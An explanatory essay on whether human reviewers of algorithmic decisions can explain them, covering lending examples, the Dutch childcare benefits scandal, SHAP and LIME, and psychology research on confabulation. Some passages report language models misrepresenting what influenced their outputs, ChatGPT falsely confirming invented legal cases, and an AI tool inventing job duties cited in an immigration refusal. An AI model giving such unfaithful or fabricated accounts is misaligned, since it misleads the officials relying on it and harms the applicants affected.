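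There is also some evidence that reviewers can correct a tool's errors, as policymakers hope. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, uses a tool that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, and child welfare staff see the prediction when they choose which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. So the failures he describes are common but not inevitable, and we can't tell from how reviewers generally behave whether a particular reviewer really decided a case.

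In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless. The ruling also requires a defendant who wants an explanation to accept a claim about what a judge would have done without a score she had seen, and he has no obvious way to check it.

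### Having to give reasons only for disagreeing

Some organisations require reviewers to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting it. According to Green, Allegheny County has required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. He lists this among the safeguards researchers should test, and there is a reasonable case for it. If overrides often make decisions worse, reviewers should have to think before making one, and a supervisor may notice reviewers who make exceptions only for people they like.

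The rule also makes disagreeing take longer than agreeing. Suppose the loan officer, who has four minutes per file, needs fifteen minutes to write a justification and get it approved. Each time she disagrees with the scorecard, she loses the time she would have spent on almost four other applicants. When she is unsure about a refusal, saving that time gives her a reason to confirm it, even though the reason has nothing to do with the applicant. Such a rule doesn't necessarily stop people from disagreeing. If Allegheny's was in force during the evaluation, its staff overrode many errors despite it, but a reviewer with a heavier workload might not.

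An invented example shows the effect on the written record. A lender's officers write reasons only when they disagree with its automated system. The system recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applications. Officers approve six of those 300 and refuse four people whom the system would have approved. The lender has now refused 298 people, and 294 of their files contain no human reason. Of the ten justifications the officers wrote, six are in the files of people who got their loans and have no refusal to challenge.

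If one of the 294 complains, the lender can show her the score and the name of the officer who confirmed it. A second officer who reviews the complaint can't tell from the file whether the first officer considered the bank's letter and rejected it, or never opened it. The second officer can examine the case again and form her own view, which may help the applicant a good deal but won't explain the original refusal. The participant in the Avola study who mentioned reports to quality assurance staff was worried about a similar arrangement.

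Requiring reasons for agreeing as well might not help, because a busy officer could paste "score below cut-off, no exceptional circumstances" into every file, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. A more promising approach is to have the officer record a provisional decision, with a sentence of reasons, before the system shows her the score. Her own view would then be on file even if she ended up agreeing with the system. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved how they worked with algorithms. The extra step takes time, which would reduce the savings that led the lender to buy the system.

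### When a quick confirmation is enough

A reviewer can confirm a recommendation quickly and still decide properly. If a delivery company's system flags an applicant for a driving job because he has no licence, the recruiter can confirm this in a few seconds. Studying irrelevant details, such as his hobbies, would waste her time and wouldn't give him a better explanation. Experienced reviewers also understand a straightforward file faster than beginners do.

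This is right, so the time a reviewer spends is only a rough guide to whether she decided. In the licence case she can answer completely by saying that the job requires a licence and he doesn't have one. The ICO's *Key findings how are employers automating their recruitment processes* goes further, saying that a simple yes-or-no filter like this doesn't make a decision at all, because it only enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. The people who wrote the rule made the choice. Similarly, the human resources manager who warns an employee about lateness might need only a minute with the clocking-in records to be able to tell him which mornings he was late.

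A low fit score is different, because often only the score makes the case look clear. The manager who glances at a candidate marked red knows that the tool rated his answers poorly, but not whether they are poor. If she had read the answers without seeing the colour, she might have found the case difficult. Similarly, the applicant's score of 560 looks like an easy refusal until somebody opens the bank's letter.

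Officers who spend less time on the lowest scores can also miss serious mistakes in the data. A wrongly recorded bankruptcy, for example, could easily push a good applicant a long way below the cut-off, where the officer is least likely to look. Concentrating on people near the cut-off still seems sensible in one respect, because a reviewer's judgement is most likely to change the result there.

A lender also can't tell from agreement alone whether its officers are making the decisions. Green criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping, because it encourages people to override good recommendations. The ICO's 2019 position, as Data Protection Report summarised it, was narrower and offers a better test. The warning sign was reviewers who routinely agreed with the outputs and couldn't demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed them. Suppose a careful officer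 would disagree with the scorecard in 3% of files. The chance that she agrees with all of the next 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so her agreement rate will quite often match that of a colleague who accepts every recommendation without reading the file.

The lender would learn more by slipping some files with obvious errors into the queue and seeing who catches them. It could also ask an officer, soon after she confirms a refusal, what in the file would have changed her mind. If she can name only a higher score, she has left the decision to the scorecard. A careful officer might say "proof that the payments were made", even if she took only twenty seconds over the file.

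## Whether the person knows why the system produced its output

A loan officer can read every page of a file and still not know why the applicant scored 560. Suppose she finds a letter in which the bank admits that it recorded missed payments by mistake. If she knows that they lowered the score by 55 points, she can add the points back, get 615 and approve the loan. If her screen shows only the total, she can't tell how much the missed payments lowered it, or whether someone had already corrected the record before the system calculated the score.

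If a loan officer gives an applicant's score any weight, part of her decision rests on considerations she can't name and so can't pass on to the applicant. She could ignore the score and decide on the file alone, and her reasons would be her own, but lenders buy scorecards so that officers will use them.

### Secrecy, bare scores and complexity

The officer may not know why the system produced its output because the vendor keeps the method secret, the lender's software shows her only a number, or the model is too complex for anyone to summarise.

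A lender that buys its scorecard from a vendor may receive the scores without the point values, which the vendor regards as a trade secret. Its loan officers then know no more than the applicant does about why the system produced a score. A court can sometimes order a company to reveal its method, as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case showed, but a loan officer can't. Governments also keep methods secret, as the Dutch government did with SyRI, a system for predicting who might commit tax or benefit fraud. In a case before a court in The Hague, the state did not disclose SyRI's risk models, indicators or data even to the judges, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE. The court prohibited the system in 2020.

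A much more ordinary problem is that the loan officer sees only a score. The scoring method may be simple, and a colleague may have the full table of points, but the officer's screen doesn't show it. The lender could easily add it, but might choose not to because officers who know the points could coach their friends.

Complexity is harder to fix. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model that turned 315 facts about each welfare recipient into a fraud risk score between 0 and 1. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained access to the model and tested it on invented people, including a mother struggling financially and a migrant man in crowded housing. Their risk scores rose as the journalists added these traits, and rose further when the invented people were also young and spoke poor Dutch. Outsiders can therefore learn how a complex model tends to behave if they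 can run it many times. A caseworker with one file and one score can't do that, and knowing the general pattern wouldn't tell her which of the 315 facts had mattered for that recipient.

Even if a vendor ended the secrecy and gave the officer the complete formula for a model like Rotterdam's, she couldn't explain the score.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands reimburses part of what parents spend on childcare, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. From 2011 the benefits division of the tax administration focused increasingly on fraud, and in 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check.

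The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation of the model in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The division trained the model on past applications that it had classified as correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Every month the model scored all the applications between 0 and 1, and the 100 with the highest scores went to staff to check by hand. The division said it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that. It approved low-risk applications automatically.

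The official who received a file could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax administration confirmed to the authority in writing that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) therefore calls the model a black box. It adds that when a model keeps learning, eventually nobody may understand how it reaches a particular result.

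That may be true of some models, but the regulator obtained eight of this model's scorecards, dated March 2016 to April 2019, which listed the indicators and their points. The points changed as the division retrained the model, but at any given time somebody there could apparently have looked up what had raised a family's score. The official seems not to have known mainly because of what the software showed her.

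Hiding the indicators could help, because a risk score isn't evidence of an error, and an official who doesn't know what raised the score might check the whole file with an open mind. She could then tell the family what she had found. But the family gets an explanation only if the official gives one, and Dutch officials often didn't. They asked parents for more evidence of their entitlement, and parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. According to Amnesty International, nobody told families that an algorithm had selected them, and they didn't learn their scores or the risk factors.

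The families lacked two explanations, for different reasons. The official couldn't have told families why the model had selected them, but she could have told a family that its childcare contract was missing a signature, because that was in the file. Giving her the scorecard would have helped her explain only the selection.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The division's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk, though it wasn't enough by itself to produce a high score. The official couldn't see this, so she couldn't tell a family about it or object to it. In July 2017 the tax administration told the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks. The director didn't concede until April 2019 that the tax administration's earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete.

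Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality in the model was discriminatory, and also unlawful because it was unnecessary. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, records that the state secretary for finance accepted the findings. Replying to Amnesty, however, the government argued that checking for citizenship didn't make nationality a risk factor. It also pointed out that the regulator hadn't established that officials ended anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty answered that it had objected to nationality helping determine whose files officials checked, and had never claimed that officials ended benefits because of it.

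Both statements about the officials can be true, which shows how badly placed they were to explain the decisions. An official could honestly have told a mother that her nationality had played no part in the decision to stop her benefits. The official wouldn't have known that the mother's nationality was part of the reason the file had been sent for review.

A later investigation by Trouw and RTL Nieuws, cited in NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, found that the algorithm also gave high risk scores to people on low incomes and spared those on high incomes an inspection. The model had learned to treat low earners as a bigger risk without being programmed to. An official without the scorecard might have checked hundreds of poor families without realising that their income had contributed to their selection.

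### What the model did and what the law did

Most of the financial damage to families came from the recovery rules, although many accounts of the scandal blame the algorithm. A high score could delay a family's payments and lead to a request for documents. If the family satisfied the official, the division paid what it owed, including arrears. If the family's papers contained a mistake, the outcome depended on the law and on how the tax administration applied it.

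A parliamentary committee found that a parent could lose the entire allowance over a typing error in a child's date of birth, NL Times reported (*Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024). According to a University of Antwerp summary, the law barred officials from reducing a repayment that was out of proportion to the mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld this interpretation several times. When people labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, officials also assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and they couldn't repay in instalments.

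Officials would have applied the same rules to a family picked at random. The model affected which families they checked, and so whose small mistakes they were likely to find. The Antwerp summary describes the model as very accurate at detecting mistakes. If so, a more accurate model would have ruined more people. Amnesty doesn't attribute all the harm to the model either.

Officials also selected people by nationality without using the system. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the Dutch tax administration investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The officials running that search knew why they had chosen those files. The childcare benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

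### Whether a responsible reviewer needs an explanation herself

Some philosophers argue that a reviewer needs to know why the system made its recommendation even if she never has to tell anyone else. Otherwise, they say, she often can't be responsible for the decision, and organisations include a reviewer in large part so that someone is responsible.

1. When a decision made with the help of AI wrongs someone, there should be a person who can fairly take the blame.
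2. The system's developers and buyers often can't, so the person who makes the final decision should.
3. People are directly to blame only for what they were in a position to know they were doing.
4. A reviewer who can't find out why the system made its recommendation is often not in that position.

The reviewer therefore needs an explanation. The first premise rests partly on incentives, since people decide more carefully when others can blame them, and partly on justice. If an employer rejects someone because of her race, she should be able to demand an apology from somebody, which she couldn't do after a natural disaster.

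These philosophers support the second premise by pointing out that many people contribute to a system, and perhaps none of them could foresee a particular bad result. Even the least biased system that developers could build might still produce a few biased recommendations.

The third premise is easiest to see outside computing. If a woman turns on a light and a freak fault electrocutes her neighbour, we don't blame her for the death, because she knew she was turning on a light but had no way of knowing she was electrocuting anyone. Similarly, a hiring manager may reject a Black applicant on the advice of a system he reasonably believes is fair. If the system marked her down for her race, he knows that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation of the system's output might reveal the discrimination, or at least make him suspicious if it mentioned her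 postcode and college.

The fourth premise also relies on cases where the reviewer's judgment differs from the system's output. Suppose the manager puts an applicant in his top three and the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a pattern of people with her qualifications soon leaving. Without knowing why the system ranked her lower, he can't compare its reasons with his own, so either decision would be arbitrary. If the system is useful only when its output matches his judgment, he gains nothing by using it.

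This goes too far, because people can settle a disagreement rationally by looking at track records. Suppose the system is right in 80% of cases and the manager in 70%, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, only the system is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and only the manager is right in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The system is therefore right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or about 63%, so following it is a sensible bet. Agreement is useful too, because they are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, which means that when they agree they are right about 90% of the time.

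A manager who defers to the system on these grounds may well be responsible for taking that risk, but he can explain the decision no better than an officer who rubber-stamps refusals. The objection therefore weakens the argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that a human in the loop can explain the decision.

The Dutch case also casts doubt on the second premise. The people who chose to include citizenship among the model's indicators, and those who decided what officials would see, were in a much better position than the official to know that the model would treat foreigners differently. It would be odd to consider only her when assigning blame.

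### How LIME and SHAP explain a score

If a model is too complex to read, software can estimate from its behaviour which facts mattered in a particular case. Two widely used tools are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, perhaps one without the missed payments and another with a different job, and records the model's score for each. It then looks for a simple formula, usually a sum of points, that closely matches those scores, giving more weight to copies that are more like the real file. In symbols, if f(z) is the model's score for a copy z, g(z) is the simple formula's score and w(z) is the weight for closeness, LIME chooses the g that makes the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² small while keeping g short. The points in g are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour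 only for files similar to this applicant's.

SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a comparison case and replaces its facts one at a time with the applicant's, recording how much each replacement changes the score. Because the size of a change can depend on which facts were replaced before it, SHAP averages over every possible order. Ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, so the software often has to estimate the average. The results always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison score.

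### Several explanations for one score

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a complex model that also gives the applicant 560. The cut-off is still 600. She has three missed payments and has recently changed jobs, and the model treats the combination as much worse than either alone. These are the scores it gives to versions of her file:

| Payment record | Same job | New job |
|---|---|---|
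| No missed payments | 640 | 630 |
| Two missed payments | 625 | 580 |
| Three missed payments | 620 | 560 |

SHAP needs a comparison case, and the lender might choose someone who has missed no payments, has stayed in the same job and scores 640. If we add the missed payments first, the score falls by 20 points, and adding the new job then lowers it by another 60. If we add the new job first, the score falls by 10 points, and adding the missed payments then lowers it by another 70. On average, the missed payments lower the score by 45 points and the new job by 35, so the missed payments look like the main reason.

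The lender could instead compare her with someone who has missed two payments and kept the same job, perhaps because that is typical of its applicants. That person scores 625. The same calculation now attributes 12.5 points to the payments and 52.5 to the job, so her job becomes the main reason even though neither she nor the model has changed.

LIME's result similarly depends on which altered copies count as close to her file. If it uses only her own file and the two copies that each remove either the missed payments or the job change, its formula gives 70 points to the payments and 60 to the job. If it also includes the copy that removes both and counts all four equally, it gives 45 and 35. Counterfactuals don't settle the matter either, because a clean record alone would have been enough for her to pass, and so would keeping her job.

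None of these answers is a mistake, because each answers a slightly different question, but the lender chooses the question. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguish cooperative situations, such as a doctor and patient who both want an accurate diagnosis, from adversarial ones, such as a bank and a loan applicant. They argue that these tools don't help in adversarial situations and may mislead, since developers can choose the settings and have no interest in explanations that raise doubts about their systems. A lender worried about complaints over how it treats people who change jobs could choose the comparison that points to missed payments.

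Raidl and colleagues also say that it makes little sense to test such explanations for correctness, because at best we can check whether they are consistent with the model's predictions. That seems too pessimistic about counterfactuals, because a regulator with access to the model could check them in seconds. The regulator would find it harder to show that 45 points was the right share of the blame.

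The officer therefore does best if her screen shows the comparison along with the result. The applicant can understand and question a statement such as "Compared with applicants who have a clean record and the same job, your missed payments counted against you most." The applicant can't do that with a bare list headed "main reasons", and an officer who reads it aloud may not realise that the software could have produced a different list.

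### When a language model writes the reasons

An officer can also ask a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to draft the refusal letter. How useful the letter is depends on the information the model has.

If the lender gives the model the scorecard's breakdown and asks it to put the 55 points into plain English, the model only rewords an existing explanation, and the officer can check the letter against the breakdown. If the model has only the file and the score of 560, it has to guess the reason. It might mention the applicant's recent change of job, which is true and sounds like a reason to refuse a loan, even if the scorecard gives no points for it. The officer can confirm from the file that she changed jobs, but not that this affected the score.

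In another arrangement, the same language model processes the file, recommends refusal and generates the explanation. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that producing the recommendation doesn't put the model in a better position to explain it. When someone asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model runs again and predicts a suitable continuation of the text, normally without access to a record of the calculations that produced the answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't solve this problem. Sarkar calls the results "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and contrasts them with the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, which depends on how the model behaves.

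He gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered yes.

The evidence Sarkar cites is now dated. By 2024 several studies had found that models failed to explain their own output accurately and sometimes systematically misrepresented what had influenced it, although one had found that models could identify the important parts of their input about as well as LIME. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because each part of the text affects what comes next, this reasoning can help produce the answer, but it can still be incomplete. For example, a model might be influenced by an applicant's name but mention only her income in its reasoning.

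Sarkar's argument shows that the officer can't take a model's explanation on trust, but it doesn't show that the explanation must be false. A model's explanation that it recommended refusal because of the missed payments could be correct, just as a person's guess can be. The officer, or more realistically the lender, can test it by removing the missed payments from the file and running the model again, several times because the answers can vary. If the model still recommends refusal in 19 out of 20 runs, the missed payments probably made little difference. People give mistaken accounts of their decisions too, but nobody can test a loan officer this way once she has seen the original file.

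### A Canadian refusal based on invented duties

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist. Powell (2026) recounts in an immigration column that Adé had a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and was a research fellow at McMaster University. The refusal letter said her job duties didn't match the work experience she had claimed.

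An AI tool made up job duties for an applicant, including wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to a Toronto Star report that haroldbasset summarised on Slashdot in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. In the refusal letter, Canada's immigration department disclosed that it had used generative AI in processing the application and stated that an officer had verified the text. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

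This seems to conflict with the department's stated policy. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a government briefing note, says that officers make every final decision to refuse an application after a thorough review, and that no automated system can refuse one or recommend refusal. It also says that the department doesn't allow the use of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. The policy may have changed, or the department may not regard summarising a file as supporting a decision. But an officer who reads a summary instead of the file may base the decision on details that aren't true of the applicant.

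It matters when the tool produced the false description. If the officer read it before deciding, the letter may have given the real cause of the refusal, even though that cause was an error. If the tool added the duties afterwards, while drafting the letter, the officer may have refused Adé for a reason the letter never mentioned. Someone reading the letter couldn't tell which had happened.

The letter was at least specific enough for Adé to see the mistake at once, because she had never built a robot panel. A letter saying only that her experience was insufficient would have hidden it. The officer could also have seen the mistake by checking the file.

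A Canadian court considered a related question in *Haghshenas*, where an applicant argued that the immigration department had used AI to refuse his work permit through Chinook, software that displays information from applicants' files. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that the judge rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. This isn't surprising, since the department says that Chinook uses no AI for decision-making and makes no recommendations. But an applicant can know that an officer made the decision without knowing whether the information on the officer's screen was correct or where it came from.

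A drafting tool could make its statements about an applicant easier to check by linking each one to the page of the file that supports it. Sarkar considers such citations genuine explanations because a reader can follow them to a source outside the model. An officer checking Adé's letter would have looked for the page about control circuits and found that there wasn't one.

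## Whether people know their own reasons

Suppose the lender scraps its scorecard, and the loan officer reads each file and decides for herself. To explain a refusal, she now only has to describe her own thinking, not a hidden formula. Most people assume that she can do this if she is honest. Psychologists have tested that assumption by changing something that might influence a decision, measuring whether it did, and asking people what had influenced them.

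### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments on whether people know their own reasons and added several of their own. In the best known, they set up a fake consumer survey, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings, and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

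Nisbett and Wilson found this position effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people's choices by changing how the garments smelled. In a similar survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and the right-hand one again did best.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by relying on common theories about what causes such choices, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, people say they preferred a pair of stockings for its quality because that is a more plausible reason than its position in the display.

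Another of their experiments supports this more directly. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it were then shown it, and they predicted almost exactly the effect that the others had reported. Those who had read the scene with the description were therefore no better at judging its effect than those who were guessing.

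If the loan officer explains her refusals this way, a colleague who took no part in the decision could have given the applicant the same reason.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence on a decision is easy to notice and is a plausible cause of it. An officer who refuses an applicant because he has no income will probably say so. She is more likely to give the wrong reason if she refused a borderline applicant because the three files before his were unusually strong.

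### Influences that resemble those on officials

Recruiters and caseworkers often form an impression of a person and then rate particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson showed each student one of two filmed interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

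The students denied that their overall opinion of the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who disliked him said instead that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him. A recruiter who dislikes a candidate could make the same mistake and write "poor communication skills" in his file, believing that this was her reason.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an unpublished study in which sixty students guessed how Michigan students had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. Depending on the experiment, this information changed their guesses a great deal or not at all, but they reported relying on it moderately every time. If the same is true of scores, an officer might say she gave the applicant's score of 560 "some weight" whether it had decided the outcome or made no difference.

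People can even fail to notice that they have changed their minds. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to do so, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along. People in the control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. Similarly, an officer who was inclined to approve a loan until she saw a low score might sincerely remember having had doubts from the start. This is another reason for her to write down a provisional decision before she sees the score.

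### Explaining a choice they never made

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person was mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" to make them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%, so about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway. A student who explained that he said "Tide" because his mother used it might have been right, but nobody could tell whether he was.

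Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals' explanations of their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants also explained three of their real choices. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had unlimited time.

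The researchers left out two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited time and saw the less similar faces noticed no more than 27%. The researchers interviewed everyone afterwards, and including every switch that participants then claimed to have noticed raised the total to 26% at most. The researchers also described such an experiment to the participants who hadn't noticed anything, and 84% of them thought they would have spotted the switches.

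Some explanations referred to features that only the unchosen face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Those features can't have been the reason for the choice. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that the woman had smiled. Psychologists call a false account that someone gives without meaning to deceive "confabulation".

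The researchers also had people rate the explanations without telling them which ones followed a switch. On average, explanations of switched choices were rated as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. An applicant therefore can't safely judge whether the loan officer's reason is true by how confident the officer sounds.

Before the main experiment, the same team had tried the switch on a computer screen in three smaller studies:

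| Choice | People | Switches noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 20 | 19% |
| Women's faces | 22 | 32% |
| Men's faces | 18 | 37% |
| Women's faces, with the card trick | 120 | 26% at most |

In the study of men's faces, eye tracking confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that the team later repeated the switch with jam and tea. When shoppers tasted their chosen jam a second time, they noticed no more than half of the switches, even when the flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Across all the jams and teas, they noticed no more than a third. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, summarises the research as showing that many people miss such switches even when researchers allow for inattention, lack of interest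 and social pressure.

According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it.

The experiment is still very different from refusing a loan. The choice of face had no consequences, and the explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, only a few words. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if they had been looking for them. Missing a switch also doesn't prove that someone never knew why she chose the original face. She may have known, but failed to compare that face with the one in her hand.

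What the experiment does establish is that people can give fluent and specific reasons for a choice that they didn't make. It doesn't tell us how often they do the same when explaining choices that they did make. Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that confabulation is normal and truthful reporting the exception, but they describe this as a radical reading of their results. (Some philosophers go on to argue that we should hold machines to the same standard as people, which is a separate question.)

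An officer handling a complaint may be in a position closer to that of the people in the experiment. Suppose the applicant complains three weeks after the refusal, and the officer opens the file to remind herself why she made the decision. She sees a high rent and a recent change of job, either of which could explain the refusal. Like the people holding the wrong photograph, she is looking at material that suggests an explanation, and she may not be able to tell whether she is remembering her reason or working out a new one from the file.

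### What the critics dispute

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings experiment as evidence against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. One can develop this objection from Nisbett and Wilson's own guess about the result, which is that shoppers may habitually pass over the items they see first, on the left, in favour of those they see later. A shopper who does this might reach the last pair, sincerely judge it the best and choose it for that reason. She would then be right that she chose it for its quality, but wouldn't know why it had seemed better than the others.

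This is a good objection to the claim that people know nothing about their reasons, and it also applies to lending. An officer who says "I thought she couldn't afford it" may be reporting accurately what she thought, even if a low score at the top of the screen led her to read the applicant's spending pessimistically. Her explanation would be useful, because the applicant could show that the spending figures were wrong and might change her mind. But it would leave out the score, which may also have made her harder to persuade. And the objection doesn't apply to an officer who never looked at the spending figures.

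Other critics think experimenters conclude too quickly that people are unaware of something. A weak test can miss things people know, so researchers should use the most sensitive test available. Shanks and St. John called this the "sensitivity criterion". Johansson and colleagues concede that they would probably have recorded more detections if they had required people to say, after each choice, whether the picture was the right one.

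The number of detections the researchers counted depended on what they asked in the interviews. Asking whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd added only one detection to the 46. They roughly doubled the total by then explaining the trick and letting people sort through the photographs, although some of the extra detections may have been lucky guesses.

Johansson and colleagues defend their approach by noting that people are rarely questioned so carefully outside the laboratory. This seems right for most official decisions. The applicant will probably ask the officer once, by telephone or letter. A tribunal might learn more by cross-examining the officer with the file in front of her, but few refused borrowers reach one.

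The timing of a question matters too. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports as valuable data when combined with other evidence, distinguished what people say while working on a problem from what they say later about why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions afterwards, even if only seconds or minutes later. They accept that researchers might get accurate reports by interrupting people in the middle of a decision, telling them to watch their own thinking, or coaching them in how to do it.

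The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. When an officer types "rent takes half her income" while reading an applicant's file, she is recording what has her attention, and there is little reason to doubt her. If she is asked three weeks later why she refused the application, she has to work out a cause. But even the note doesn't show that the rent caused the refusal, because she may have typed the same thing in the files of people she approved.

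Some early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never properly defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot access. They also reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that people did have some access to their reasons. They recommended that psychologists study when people have such access instead of asking whether they have it.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that they picked badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied being influenced by position to avoid looking silly, and that an influence could have contributed to a choice without being its main cause. So nobody can use their results to estimate how often a loan officer or a caseworker gives the wrong reason.

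### Bail decisions and simple rules

There is less evidence about professionals making decisions that matter. In a 2003 study of bail decisions in two English courts, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared two models of how magistrates decide. One followed the principles of due process, under which magistrates should weigh all the relevant information. The other was a simple rule called the matching heuristic.

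The matching heuristic checks a few facts in a fixed order and stops as soon as one of them points towards the stricter decision. For example:

1. If the prosecution has opposed bail, refuse it.
2. Otherwise, if an earlier bench refused bail, refuse it.
3. Otherwise, if the police kept the defendant in custody, refuse bail.
4. Otherwise, grant bail.

A magistrate who follows this rule never weighs one factor against another. If the prosecution opposes bail, she decides without considering the defendant's job or family.

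Dhami found that the simple rule predicted the decisions better in both courts. She described the magistrates as "passing the buck" because they relied on what the police, the prosecution and a previous bench had already decided. A magistrate in one of those courts might explain refusing bail by citing the seriousness of the charge and the risk that the defendant would abscond. If the prosecutor's request had settled the matter, that explanation would be a rationalisation.

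But a rule can predict decisions without being the way people make them. If prosecutors oppose bail mainly in serious cases, a magistrate who thinks only about seriousness will usually agree with them and so appear to be copying them. Dhami's results count against this explanation, since the earlier decisions weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. However, the psychologist Arndt Bröder and a colleague pointed out that her simple rule had one more adjustable setting than the rival model, which made it easier to fit to the data.

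Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges’ decisions*, tried a fairer test. They took 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town, let each kind of model use as many facts as suited it best, and tested the models on cases not used to build them. They did not reproduce Dhami's result, but the simple rule did almost as well as the weighing model with only a fraction of the facts. This comparison isn't perfect either, because the researchers couldn't work out how the judges traded fines against licence suspensions and prison terms, and had to count all three equally.

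Leiser and Schatzberg also wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts of how they decided, but both judges declined to discuss it. The researchers relied instead on remarks they heard while attending about 60 trials. A judge might tell a driver, for instance, that he ought to lose his licence but would get a different penalty because he needed to drive for a living. That may have been the judge's real reason, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to know whether the judge was equally lenient with other people who drove for a living.

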